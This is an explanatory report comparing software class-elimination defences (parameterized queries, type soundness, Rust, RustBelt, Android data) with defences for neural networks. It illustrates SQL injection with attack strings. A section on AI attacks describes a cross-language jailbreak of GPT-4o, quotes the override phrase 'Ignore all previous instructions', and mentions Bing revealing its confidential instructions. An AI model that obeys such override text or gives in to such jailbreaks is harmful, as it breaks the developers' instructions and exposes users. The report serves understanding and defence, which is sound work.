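# Eliminating whole vulnerability classes by construction, in software and in neural networks

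## What it means to eliminate a class of vulnerabilities

A bug is an error that makes a program do something its developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read other people's records or run commands on someone else's server. There are two public catalogues of vulnerabilities. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers each flaw in each product separately. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, numbers the kinds of flaw, so one CWE entry can cover any number of CVE entries. For example, SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command, is CWE-89 in every product.

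A vulnerability class is the set of all flaws that share one cause. A point fix removes one known flaw, or blocks one known attack, and leaves the cause in place. Eliminating a class means designing a system so that no flaw in the class can occur, whatever the input and however careless the developer. Memory-safe programming languages are the standard example. A program in Java, or in Rust outside its marked "unsafe" blocks, cannot write past the end of a list into the memory next to it, which is why Google has been moving new Android code to such languages. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged software companies to eliminate whole classes of flaw instead of handling them case by case.

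Neural networks, such as those behind image recognition and chatbots, have vulnerabilities too. Their developers mostly respond by adding filters or training further on known attacks, but new attacks keep appearing. It is an open question whether any architecture or training method can rule out a class of failures in a network, as a memory-safe language does in a program, or whether failures in learned functions can only be repaired one at a time. To judge the candidates, we need to define precisely what the software defences achieve, which a login page can illustrate.

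### SQL injection, from the joined string to the parameterized query

Databases take their commands in SQL, a text language. When someone logs in, the website has to ask its database whether any user has that name and that password. Sites normally store a hash of the password, a scrambled fingerprint, so the question is really about the name and the hash. The obvious way to ask is to join pieces of text:

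```
"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND hash = '" + hash + "'"
```

The Java coding rules of SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, include a login check of nearly this shape as a warning. With an honest visitor it works. Alice types her name and password, and the database receives:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND hash = '5f2c'
```

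That line of text is all the database has. It tells command from data by punctuation: whatever stands between single quotes is data. But the visitor supplied part of the line, and nothing stops a visitor from supplying punctuation as well. Suppose an attacker enters `alice' --` as the name and any password at all:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND hash = '90be'
```

The quote after "alice" ends the data early. The two hyphens begin a comment, which most database servers skip, according to MITRE's *CWE-89*. The remaining query selects Alice's row without checking the password, so the site logs the attacker in as Alice.

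Now the developer hears about this and makes the page reject any name that contains two hyphens. This is a point fix. An attacker who knows about the filter enters `alice' OR 'a'='b` instead:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' OR 'a'='b' AND hash = '90be'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition now means "the name is alice, or a equals b and the hash matches". The second half is never true, but the first half is true of Alice's row, so the attacker gets in again, this time without a hyphen. Security researchers use the term "adaptive attack" for an attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

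The developer could reject or delete single quotes, but rejecting them would lock out everyone called O'Reilly, and silently deleting them would record the wrong name, as MITRE points out. The developer could instead escape each quote, which means adding a mark so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. Escaping would stop both attacks above, but it would not protect a page elsewhere on the same site that looks up an order by number. Programmers do not put quotes around numbers, so the input `7 OR 1=1` fetches every order in the table without containing a quote to escape. MITRE lists unquoted fields first among the ways around such defences.

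Taking the job away from individual developers doesn't help much either. The web language PHP once had a feature called magic quotes that automatically escaped all visitor input. It didn't protect numbers or column names, missed text that a program had stored earlier and then read back, and failed in some character encodings. PHP's maintainers removed it in version 5.4.

Even a database's own developers can get escaping wrong. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, supplies official escaping functions, and four of them failed to neutralize quotes in text with invalid character codes, according to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025). The flaw was exploitable only where an application passed the escaped text to psql, PostgreSQL's interactive terminal. Rapid7 (2025), the security company that found it, traced it to the assumption that properly escaped input is harmless. Attackers seem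 to have found the flaw before Rapid7 did. Help Net Security's *A PostgreSQL zero-day was also exploited in US Treasury hack (CVE-2025-1094)* (2025) reported that Rapid7 found in tests that the known route into the Treasury's remote-support software in December 2024 could not have run commands without the PostgreSQL flaw. The attackers' use of it is an inference from reconstructing the attack, but a fairly strong one.

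A parameterized query changes the order of events. The program first sends the database a command with gaps in it:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = $1 AND hash = $2
```

The database parses this text immediately, which means it works out the grammatical structure of a request to fetch an id where one column equals one value and another column equals a second value. The program sends the two values afterwards, separately from the command. According to PostgreSQL's documentation page *PREPARE*, the database parses and analyses the statement when the program prepares it, and the program supplies the values when it executes the statement. The database may pick a different search plan for different values, but it does not parse the command again.

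If the attacker now enters `alice' --`, the database looks for a user whose name is that entire string and finds nobody. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, the non-profit that web developers usually consult on security, describes the same outcome for the OR attack. A user named O'Reilly can log in, and the developer doesn't have to think about hyphens, quotes, comments or character encodings. Because the defence doesn't rely on a list of attacks, inventing a new one doesn't help the attacker.

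### How a neural network differs from a written program

A neural network is also a function that takes in numbers (the pixels of an image, or codes for pieces of words) and returns numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the output to the next layer. Engineers write this arithmetic, but training sets the weights, of which a large language model has billions. Training runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

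To compare a neural network with the login page, let f(x) be the network's output on input x. Training searches for weights that make the average error small over a finite set of examples x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Eliminating a class of vulnerabilities means that, for every x, f(x) is not a certain kind of output. A small average error over n examples does not imply this. The network usually behaves well on inputs outside the training set, which is the purpose of training, but no line of code guarantees that it will. When it misbehaves, there is no faulty line to correct, so developers ordinarily collect examples of the misbehaviour and train the network further.

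Developers first train a language model to predict the next word over a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The safety part of that set pairs requests the model should not satisfy with suitable replies. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), who describe this process in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, note that the model can act on many more inputs than fine-tuning can cover.

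This report refers repeatedly to three kinds of attack on neural networks. The first is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Attackers usually make one by keeping the model's weights fixed and changing the pixels slightly in whatever direction increases the error, whereas training changes the weights to reduce it.

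A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Williams-King and colleagues asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o which tools one needs to break into a car, and it refused whether they asked in English or Japanese. When they asked in Japanese but requested an answer in English, it began listing hammers and crowbars. They suspect that the safety training included examples in each language but none that mixed the two. They could not check this because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

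In a prompt injection, a language model reads text in material such as a web page or an email and follows it as an instruction. This would not happen in a model with instruction-data separation, which acts on text marked as instruction and never on text marked as data. Williams-King and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for a user's own message that overrides the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and their examples are of this kind. They say the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" was enough to defeat the system prompt on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, a strong claim for which they cite a news article and an encyclopedia of internet memes. Microsoft's Bing assistant, given a similar phrase, replied that its instructions were confidential and then printed the start of them.

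### Five questions to ask of any defence

The login page shows that a defence can look thorough and still be a point fix. Magic quotes ran automatically on all visitor input but did not eliminate any class of vulnerabilities. Five questions distinguish point fixes from defences that eliminate a whole class, and they apply to both database interfaces and neural networks.

1. Can the excluded behaviour be defined without listing attacks? "No name containing two hyphens" is a list with one item on it. "No text from a visitor ever becomes part of the command" is a definition.
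2. Does the exclusion hold for every input? A test yields an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal, and a rate of zero describes only the attacks somebody tried. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated set changes the result, either for a single input or for a whole model.
3. Does it hold by a checked rule? The alternatives are a developer's care, which lapses, and the success of training, which nobody can read off the weights.
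4. Which parts must be correct for the guarantee to hold? These parts, such as a compiler, are its trusted base. A smaller trusted base is easier to inspect.
5. Does the class cover the harm people care about? The answer depends on the threat model, the statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants. A guarantee can be perfectly sound and concern an attack that nobody would bother to make.

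Cost belongs beside the answers, because a network that ignores its input is immune to every attack on the list.

Parameterized queries largely meet the definition. MITRE describes SQL injection, without referring to any attack string, as input that the database interprets as SQL instead of ordinary user data. *SQL Injections*, a University of Wisconsin textbook chapter, lists among the conditions for an attack that the program builds the command while it runs and builds it partly from user input. Removing either condition eliminates the class. Parameterized queries prevent injection for every input because the database finishes parsing the command before the value arrives. However, a program cannot pass a table name, column name, or sort direction as a parameter. For these, OWASP advises developers to match the visitor's choice against a fixed list in the code and let only the listed text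 into the query.

A parameterized query alone fails the checked rule, because developers have to choose to use it and then use it properly. They can call the safe interface and still join the visitor's text into the command beforehand. SEI says Java's version prevents injection "when used correctly" and includes an example with that same interface among its noncompliant code. CISA and the FBI point out that the MySQL database has offered prepared statements, the mechanism behind parameterized queries, since 2004. Twenty years later, SQL injection was still on MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses, and the two agencies were writing because attackers had just used it against thousands of organizations through a file-transfer product.

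Nothing forced developers to use parameterized queries. In *Safe Coding*, a technical report from Google's security engineers, Kern (2025) argues that injection and memory errors both arise when developers unknowingly break the unstated safety conditions of common programming constructs. On Kern's account, neither teaching developers nor hunting for bugs afterwards has reduced these flaws to an acceptable level. Google's remedy is a library that requires query text to have a special type, TrustedSqlString. A type is a label that the compiler checks before the program runs, while translating source code into a form a machine can run. An ordinary string, such as one a visitor typed, has the wrong type, so a program that tries to use it as a query does not compile. Parameterized queries combined with this rule eliminate SQL injection as a class.

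The trusted base is then the compiler, the query library, the database's own parser, and any code that has permission to skip the rule. In a submission to the US standards institute NIST, Google likened such code to Rust's "unsafe" blocks, and reported that it is rare and that each instance must pass review by a security specialist. The library can also contain mistakes, but its maintainers can fix each one in a single place, whereas queries built by joining strings may be scattered over thousands of files.

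SQL injection can let an attacker read or delete whole tables, log in as someone else and, in some setups, run commands on the server. Eliminating it does not prevent all unauthorized access to a database. OWASP describes an attacker who swaps one legal value for another, such as by changing the order number in a web address to another customer's. The database runs the query exactly as the developer wrote it and returns that customer's order. Preventing this requires an access check, which a parameterized query doesn't provide. Parameterized queries take little extra work in new code, and preparing a statement can even save time, since the database parses it once and executes it many times. Old code takes more work because someone has to find and rewrite every query built by joining strings.

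### Who made the comparison with AI

Security engineers have been telling AI researchers about class elimination for some years. An early and blunt example is *Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022), a post about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. For one client, elspood, an engineer who had been attacking and defending computer systems for a living since 2000, ran a test attack every year and reported the same cross-site scripting hole each time. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's text run as code in another visitor's browser. The client kept writing longer filters against the previous year's attack. The actual fix was to encode text where the page displays it, so that the browser shows it instead of running it.

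The practitioner elspood looked for fixes that would "make it impossible for a developer to introduce this class of vulnerability" and found them for only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities. That figure is one person's estimate, given without a tally, so it should not carry much weight. How such fixes work is more informative. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, vanished from web applications because web developers lost direct access to memory.

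That is also where elspood doubted that the method would carry over, since limits on what an interface can do are unlikely to suit most AI research agendas. The software industry needed to see a great many attacks before anyone understood the right fix, and elspood also worried that alignment researchers may not get to see many failures of a kind before one is fatal. This second worry has not held up for the attacks defined above. Williams-King and colleagues cite the researcher Nicholas Carlini for some 9,000 papers on adversarial images, which have produced no satisfactory lasting defence. A shortage of examples therefore cannot be the obstacle, and the first doubt looks like the serious one. Web developers lost little by giving up access to memory, but it is much less clear what a language model could give up with so little loss, since people use it mostly to follow instructions in text.

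Three years later, Williams-King, Le, Adam Oberman and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio made a fuller comparison between safety fine-tuning and the long effort to patch programs in C and C++, languages that let a programmer write to any address in memory. In their example, a program writes to slot 100 of a list whose 100 slots are numbered 0 to 99, which changes an unrelated variable stored next to the list. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that modern computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, so an attacker who controls such a write may be able to plant new instructions. Decades of patches and detection tools did not eliminate these errors, and Williams-King and colleagues see only two real solutions, a language in which the error cannot happen or a formal proof that the program is free of it. They see the same missing boundary between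 instructions and data in a language model, which receives the system prompt and the user's message as one string of text. This resembles the joined login query, although some security specialists hold that prompt injection differs fundamentally from SQL injection.

Williams-King and colleagues conclude that attackers will keep winning until developers design models for security from the start. They support this by analogy and with a handful of single exchanges with models from 2024, which show that fine-tuning left gaps but not that no training could close them. The analogy with software is also imperfect, as they partly concede. A memory-safe language can exclude bad writes because they are easy to define: the slot number is below zero or past the end of the list. They would like theorems about harmless behaviour, but they grant that the theorems people care about involve things that are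 hard to define formally, including human intentions. A jailbreak succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer, and so far no one has defined "harmful" in a way that a compiler could check.

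## Software: the proofs and the deployment record

A compiler can rule out bad writes because computer scientists have defined the error exactly and proved that a mechanical check of a program's text excludes it. This property is called type soundness. Before a program runs, a type checker gives every expression a type, such as whole number or text. A type system is sound for some kind of error if no program the checker accepts can produce that error on any input.

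### How a soundness proof works

The British computer scientist Robin Milner proved the classic result in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978). He gave a small language a mathematical meaning in which senseless operations, such as adding a number to a true-or-false value, produce a special result called "wrong", and he proved that a program with a type never produces it. In *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (1994), Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen gave the proof the form that most language designers now follow. They treat running a program as rewriting it one step at a time. Take this expression:

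```
if 3 < 5 then 1 + 2 else 0
```

It rewrites to `if true then 1 + 2 else 0`, then to `1 + 2`, then to `3`, which is a finished value. Some expressions are neither finished nor able to take a step. `true + 1` is one of them, because the rule for addition applies only to numbers. Such an expression is "stuck", which is the formal counterpart of an error. The proof that a program never gets stuck rests on two lemmas:

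- Progress: an expression that has a type is either a finished value or can take another step.
- Preservation: if an expression has a type and takes a step, the result has the same type.

Suppose the checker accepts a program e₀, which then runs through e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. Preservation guarantees that each of these has a type, and progress guarantees that none is stuck. The program therefore never reaches `true + 1`, however long it runs. Designers prove the two lemmas once, by going through the language's rules, and the result covers every program the checker accepts.

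The check also covers every input. For a function that takes a number n, the checker goes through the body once, assuming only that n is a number, and never tries particular values such as 5 or 6. A test suite establishes results only for the values it runs.

In exchange, the checker rejects some programs that would run without error. `if true then 1 else true + 1` always gives 1 because the second branch never runs, but the checker rejects it because that branch has no type. The theorem also covers only the errors that count as "stuck". A program with a type can still run forever or return the wrong answer.

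### Rust and the use-after-free

Adding a number to a truth value is of little use to an attacker, but a use-after-free can be very useful. It occurs when a program hands a piece of memory back to the system and then goes on using it, as in these three lines of C:

```
char *name = strdup("alice");
free(name);
puts(name);
```

The first line copies "alice" into fresh memory and stores the address in `name`. The second releases that memory. The third prints whatever is now at that address. By then, another part of the program may have received the same memory and filled it with text from a visitor. If the memory had held the address of a function that the program still calls, an attacker who supplies that text may be able to choose what the program does next.

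Java prevents this with a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees memory only when nothing refers to it any more. The collector uses time and memory that an operating system often cannot spare. Rust achieves the same safety mostly through rules that the compiler checks in advance. Every value has exactly one owner, a variable, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Passing the value to a function usually moves ownership to that function, and the old variable can no longer be used. Code can also borrow a value by holding a reference to it without owning it. No reference may outlive the value, and at any moment a value may have either any number of read-only references or a single reference that permits changes, but not both.

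The C program above looks like this in Rust:

```
let name = String::from("alice");
let r = &name;
drop(name);
println!("{}", r);
```

Here `&name` borrows the text, and `drop` frees it. The compiler rejects line 3 because `drop` takes ownership of the text while `r` is still borrowing it. The borrow begins on line 2 and lasts until line 4, where `r` is last used. The compiler can determine this without running the program or knowing what the text is. If the programmer deletes line 4, the borrow ends on line 2 and the program compiles.

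The rule about changing a value catches a less obvious version of the same bug:

```
let mut names = vec![String::from("alice")];
let first = &names[0];
names.push(String::from("bob"));
println!("{}", first);
```

A list like `names` occupies one continuous block of memory. When the block is full, adding an item moves the whole list to a bigger block and frees the old one, which would leave `first` pointing at freed memory. Whether this happens depends on how much spare room the list has when the program runs, but the compiler rejects the `push` in either case. `push` needs a reference that permits changes, and the compiler doesn't allow one while `first`, a read-only reference into the list, is still in use.

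Professional programmers make this mistake. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists a bug of this kind among recent fixes to Bun, the program Sumner created for running JavaScript outside a browser. Bun kept network streams in a table, and a user's code could make the table reorganize while Bun still held addresses pointing into it. Bun was written in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer.

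### Unsafe blocks and what RustBelt proved

Rust's rules also reject harmless programs. A programmer who wants to change two different items of a list `v` at once might write:

```
let a = &mut v[0];
let b = &mut v[1];
```

If the program then uses both references, the compiler rejects it because it treats each line as borrowing the whole list. Using both would be safe, since the two items don't overlap. To allow this, Rust's standard library offers a function, `split_at_mut`, that cuts a list in two at a given position and returns a changeable reference to each part. Rust's rules don't allow an efficient version of that function, so its essential step is in a block marked `unsafe`. In such a block, a programmer may do a few additional things, such as following a raw address or calling a function in C. The compiler's other checks still apply.

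When programmers write an unsafe block, they promise that the code follows the rules even though the compiler cannot verify it. Progress and preservation apply only to code that the checker accepts, so a single unsafe block in a library in principle voids the guarantee for every program that uses the library.

*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan, Krebbers and Dreyer, 2018) proves that a program made of safe Rust code and verified libraries cannot commit a memory error. The proof gives each type a meaning in terms of memory. For example, the meaning of a mutable reference includes the exclusive right to use the memory it points to for a certain period. Every typing rule is shown to respect these meanings, so safe code always keeps to them. A library with unsafe blocks counts as verified only if somebody has proved separately that each of its functions does what its type promises. The whole argument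 was checked by computer with the proof assistant Coq.

RustBelt proves the safety of several widely used parts of Rust's standard library, including its tools for sharing data between threads. The work also uncovered an error in one of them, the mutex, which lets one thread at a time use a piece of data. The theorem is about a simplified core of Rust that lacks some features of the real language. It doesn't cover the compiler that people actually run, or unverified unsafe code, which is most unsafe code. It does establish that safe code keeps its safety guarantee when the unsafe code it relies on is correct and sits behind well-designed functions.

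### Injection as a change in the parse tree

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), by Zhendong Su and Gary Wassermann, defines injection attacks by how a database parses a query. Before the database runs a query, its parser arranges the text into a tree, in which small pieces such as numbers and column names combine into comparisons, and comparisons into conditions. Su and Wassermann call a query an attack if a visitor's input changes this structure. More precisely, the input is harmless if some node of the tree covers exactly the input's text and is of a kind the developer allows, such as a number.

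Consider the page that looks up an order by its number. If the visitor types `7`, the condition is `id = 7`, and the number node covers exactly what the visitor typed. If the visitor types `7 OR 1=1`, the parser produces this:

```
OR
├── id = 7
└── 1 = 1
```

The smallest node that contains all of the visitor's text is the OR at the top, but that node also contains `id =`, which the developer wrote. No node contains only the visitor's text, so the query is an attack. The definition doesn't mention quotes, hyphens or any known attack string.

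Su and Wassermann implemented the definition in SQLCheck, a tool that surrounds each input with secret markers, parses the marked query and blocks it if any pair of markers doesn't enclose a permitted node. They reported no missed attacks and no false alarms on several web applications. Parameterized queries get the same result without a run-time check, because the database parses the query before it receives the value. Neither approach stops a visitor who changes order 7 to order 8, because the parse tree stays the same. No rule about syntax can catch this access-control failure, which OWASP warned about.

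### Why the checks scale

Checks of this kind work on programs of millions of lines because they are local. A Rust function's signature gives its name, the types it takes and returns, and which inputs any references in the result borrow from. The compiler checks the function's body against the signature once. When it checks code that calls the function, it uses only the signature. Adding a thousand functions adds a thousand small checks, and the compiler doesn't have to consider how all the functions might interact.

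The guarantees also compose. If two pieces of code each pass the type checker, only the types where they meet need checking when a program joins them. A team can therefore rely on these guarantees in strangers' code without reading it, as long as it contains no unsafe blocks.

A checker that guarantees both properties must reject some correct programs, because Rice's theorem implies that no checker can accept exactly the safe programs and reject all others. Programmers adapt by rewriting code until it passes. This would be intolerable if the rewriting were hard or the rejected programs were valuable. In practice, most rejected Rust programs have an equivalent that the compiler accepts, and programmers can write most of the rest using unsafe blocks.

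### Android's figures

Proofs are about idealized languages, so the effect of real ones has to be measured in deployment. Google began steering new Android code towards memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. In September 2024, Google reported that this share had fallen to 24%, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that it had fallen below 20% for the first time. Google puts the industry norm at 70%.

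The 2024 result is partly a projection, because Google had counted 27 memory-safety vulnerabilities by that September's security bulletin and scaled this up to 36 for the year. The 2025 share covers changes from Google and from outside open-source projects, in both safe and unsafe languages. Vander Stoep published it in November and expected little to change by the end of the year because of Android's 90-day patch window. The share of memory errors can also fall because other kinds of flaw have multiplied. This happened in 2023, an unusually busy year for reports, when the share fell although the number of memory errors rose slightly. Over the whole period, however, the number has also fallen.

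The errors declined even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that people keep finding and fixing flaws, so old code contains fewer than new code of the same kind. If a flaw survives λ years on average and its chance of discovery stays constant, the share still present after t years is e^(−t/λ). In Android and the Chromium browser λ is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has e⁻², or about one seventh, of the flaws it started with. An academic study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which imply that somewhat under a third remain after five years. Either way, flaws are concentrated in recent code, so a team that writes only its new code in a safe language removes most of the risk without rewriting anything. In Google's simulation of a codebase that doubles every six years and takes ten years to switch languages, the number of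 memory flaws fell sharply even while the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, before release, in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical density of about 1,000 per million that he gives for C and C++.

One flaw is a very small sample. If such flaws occur independently at a constant rate, finding one in 5 million lines is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true rate as high as 1.1 per million, still about 900 times lower than for C and C++. The Rust code is also young, and some of its flaws have not yet had time to surface. As a rough estimate based on Google's average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, two-year-old code would have revealed 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%, of its flaws, so adjusting for the code's age would roughly double the Rust figure.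 This assumes that flaws in Rust are found as quickly as flaws in C++, but a rare flaw in an unsafe block could be harder to spot.

Other objections are harder to quantify. Vander Stoep doesn't explain how Google arrived at 1,000 per million, or whether the C++ behind that figure did similar jobs to the Rust. Google chose what to count, did the counting, and has a large stake in the conclusion. It was also hardening its remaining C and C++ over the same years, and acknowledges that this may have contributed to the decline. Together, these problems might make the advantage look several times larger than it is, but it is hard to see how they could produce a factor of a thousand.

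Rust's safety does not appear to have slowed Android's developers down. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Android's own programmers and found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes. Among medium and large changes, developers had to roll back the Rust ones about a quarter as often. Android's teams chose what to write in Rust, so some of the gap may reflect easier projects.

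Old code remains a problem even when new code is safe. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), the worst of the 216 flaws fixed in Android's November 2026 update is a write past the end of a buffer, which could let an attacker run code on a phone without the owner doing anything. The flaw is in a C++ file that creates preview images. The file has a 2017 copyright notice, but nobody has established when the error was introduced. About 44% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix.

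### Cross-site scripting and SQL injection in the field

Google has applied the same approach to cross-site scripting, the flaw that elspood's client kept patching every year. Its libraries assign a special type to text that is safe to place in a web page, and page templates encode any string without that type before inserting it. Kern's team developed this method alongside the typed query strings described in the previous section. Google calls it a "remarkable success" in eliminating cross-site scripting, but gives no figures for it in the post that documents memory safety in detail. The claim is plausible because the mechanism is the same, but there is much less public evidence for it than for Android's results.

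The rest of the industry has had access to both fixes for many years and still has both flaws. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. MITRE says the ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records, and its *News & Events* (2026) had announced no newer ranking as of late October 2026. Attackers are known to have exploited seven of the cross-site scripting flaws in that set and four of the SQL injection flaws, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection, a closely related flaw in which a visitor's text ends up in a command to the server.

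In August 2026, CISA published a review of two years of vulnerabilities. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to what MITRE calls "stubborn weaknesses", kinds of flaw that have made the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common kinds would have counted as "unforgivable" by a standard MITRE proposed in 2007, because they are well documented and trivial to exploit. CISA blames the culture of software companies and their slowness to adopt safer designs, rather than technical obstacles.

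The difference between memory errors in Android and SQL injection elsewhere is probably due to whether developers can skip the defence. An Android developer who writes in Rust cannot skip the memory rules, whereas a web developer can always build queries by joining strings, unless the compiler rejects them as it does at Google. The persistence of SQL injection is therefore evidence about optional defences, not evidence against class elimination.

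### What still gets through

The one potential vulnerability in Android's Rust code was in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library, where an unsafe block wrote past the end of a buffer. Google caught the error before any public release and found that attackers could not have exploited it on phones with Scudo, Android's default memory allocator. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible regions called guard pages, so a write that runs off the end crashes the program instead of silently damaging other data. This is a reason to keep older defences such as Scudo in place. Vander Stoep estimates that about 4% of Android's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, and he argues that even this code has fewer errors than the same amount of C or C++, perhaps because reviewers check it more carefully.

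The Linux kernel received its first CVE for Rust code in December 2025. The flaw was in a rewritten version of Binder, which passes messages between Android programs. An unsafe block removed an item from a linked list, a chain in which each item stores the addresses of its neighbours. According to the comment above the block, this was safe because the item was either in that list or in no list. But a function elsewhere in the driver moved all the items to a temporary list, released its lock and then worked through them. A second thread could then try to remove an item from the original list while the first thread was using it in the temporary one, and the two could corrupt the stored addresses. The justification was in a comment, which the compiler can't check, and it depended on code elsewhere in the driver. Rust's signatures are meant to eliminate this kind of dependence.

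Similar problems occur where Rust code interacts with code in other languages. Sumner used an AI model to move Bun to Rust, and some of the code it wrote gave a C library the address of a block of memory so that the library could close a connection. The library closes the connection slightly later, but Rust freed the block as soon as the surrounding code finished, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it a second time. The program compiled because the compiler cannot check what C code does with an address. A second copy of the model found the error in review.

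These flaws all come from the trusted base, and they are rare. Logic errors, where the developer wrote the wrong instructions, are common, and memory safety does not prevent them. Missing authorization, where a program fails to check whether a user may do something, rose from ninth to fourth on MITRE's 2025 list. A separate entry, for flaws that let a user see somebody else's order by changing the order number, rose from thirtieth to twenty-fourth. Errors unrelated to memory safety now make up more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities.

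A sound language can also make a failure less dangerous. Bun's old Zig code had an off-by-one error that could write just past the end of a table. The Rust version inherited the mistake, but Rust checks the position while the program runs, so Bun crashed with an error message instead of overwriting memory, which an attacker might have used to take control.

### Can point fixes catch up?

Part of the case for eliminating whole classes of flaws is that fixing them one at a time never finishes the job, and there is decent evidence for this from before 2026. Maddie Stone, a researcher at Google, kept count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. Her team, Project Zero, knew of 24 in 2020, six of them closely related to previously disclosed flaws. For 2022 she counted 41, of which 17 were variants of earlier ones. In these cases the maker had fixed the reported bug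 but left something nearby that an attacker could use. One was a use-after-free in Apple's Safari browser. Apple's engineers fixed it in 2013, a reorganization of the code brought it back in 2016, and attackers were using it by early 2022. The counts include only the zero-days that defenders noticed, so the true proportion of variants could be higher or lower.

AI has since made bugs easier to find. In April 2026, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's engineers had not come across any kind of flaw that human experts can find and the model can't. The company argued that a sufficiently good bug-finder could find every flaw in Firefox, because the number of flaws is finite and the browser's modular design lets people reason about it. If so, fixing bugs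 one at a time could eliminate a whole class of vulnerabilities, which contradicts most of this section.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that the official advisory for Firefox 150 has just over 40 CVE entries and credits Claude with three. Mozilla often groups bugs that its own staff find under a single number, which may account for much of the gap but makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many of the 271 were serious. The results also don't suggest that few flaws remain. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) describes its engineers finding dozens more after the first results came in. A stronger model, Claude Mythos, then found 271. Each improvement in the search has so far revealed more flaws than the one before, so although the total is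 finite, nobody knows its size.

A simplified version of Google's decay model helps compare the two strategies. If developers introduce b new flaws a year and each flaw survives λ years on average, the number present settles at b × λ. With 100 new flaws a year and an average lifetime of 2.5 years, that is 250. If AI cuts the average lifetime to three months, the number falls to 25 and stays there. If developers instead adopt a language that reduces b to zero and the average lifetime stays at 2.5 years, the 250 fall to about 34 after five years and 5 after ten. With both changes, about 5 remain after one year. These figures are invented, but whatever the values, faster fixing only lowers the number of flaws that persist, and that number falls to zero only if developers stop introducing new ones.

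Mozilla's argument also applies to attackers, who can use the same models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's finding that monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities doubled between January and July 2026, from 5,045 to 10,477. The number that attackers exploited rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18. Google thinks most of the increase came from flaws that were already public, possibly because AI tools can work out from a patch what it repairs. An AI system found a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Attackers can learn from every point fix where to look on machines that have not installed it. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 CVEs for the whole year, and defenders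 have to sort through them and install the patches.

AI models may also have weakened the best argument against class elimination, which is the work of replacing old code. Mozilla said it could not stop everything to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust would prevent only certain classes of flaw anyway. A few weeks later, Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. His team had been testing every change with a tool that detects memory errors and running the program on random inputs around the clock, but it was still fixing use-after-free bugs one by one, and Sumner saw no end to it. He points out that most of those bugs are compile errors in safe Rust.

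The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once. The model first produced a line-by-line Rust equivalent of the Zig code, then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then fixed failures until Bun's entire test suite passed on six platforms. At least two other copies reviewed each piece of work, with instructions to look for faults. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The new version had 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most arose where the same line means different things in the two languages. In one, the release build lost a data update because the update was inside a kind of check that Rust omits from release builds. The compiler accepted the code because nothing about it was unsafe.

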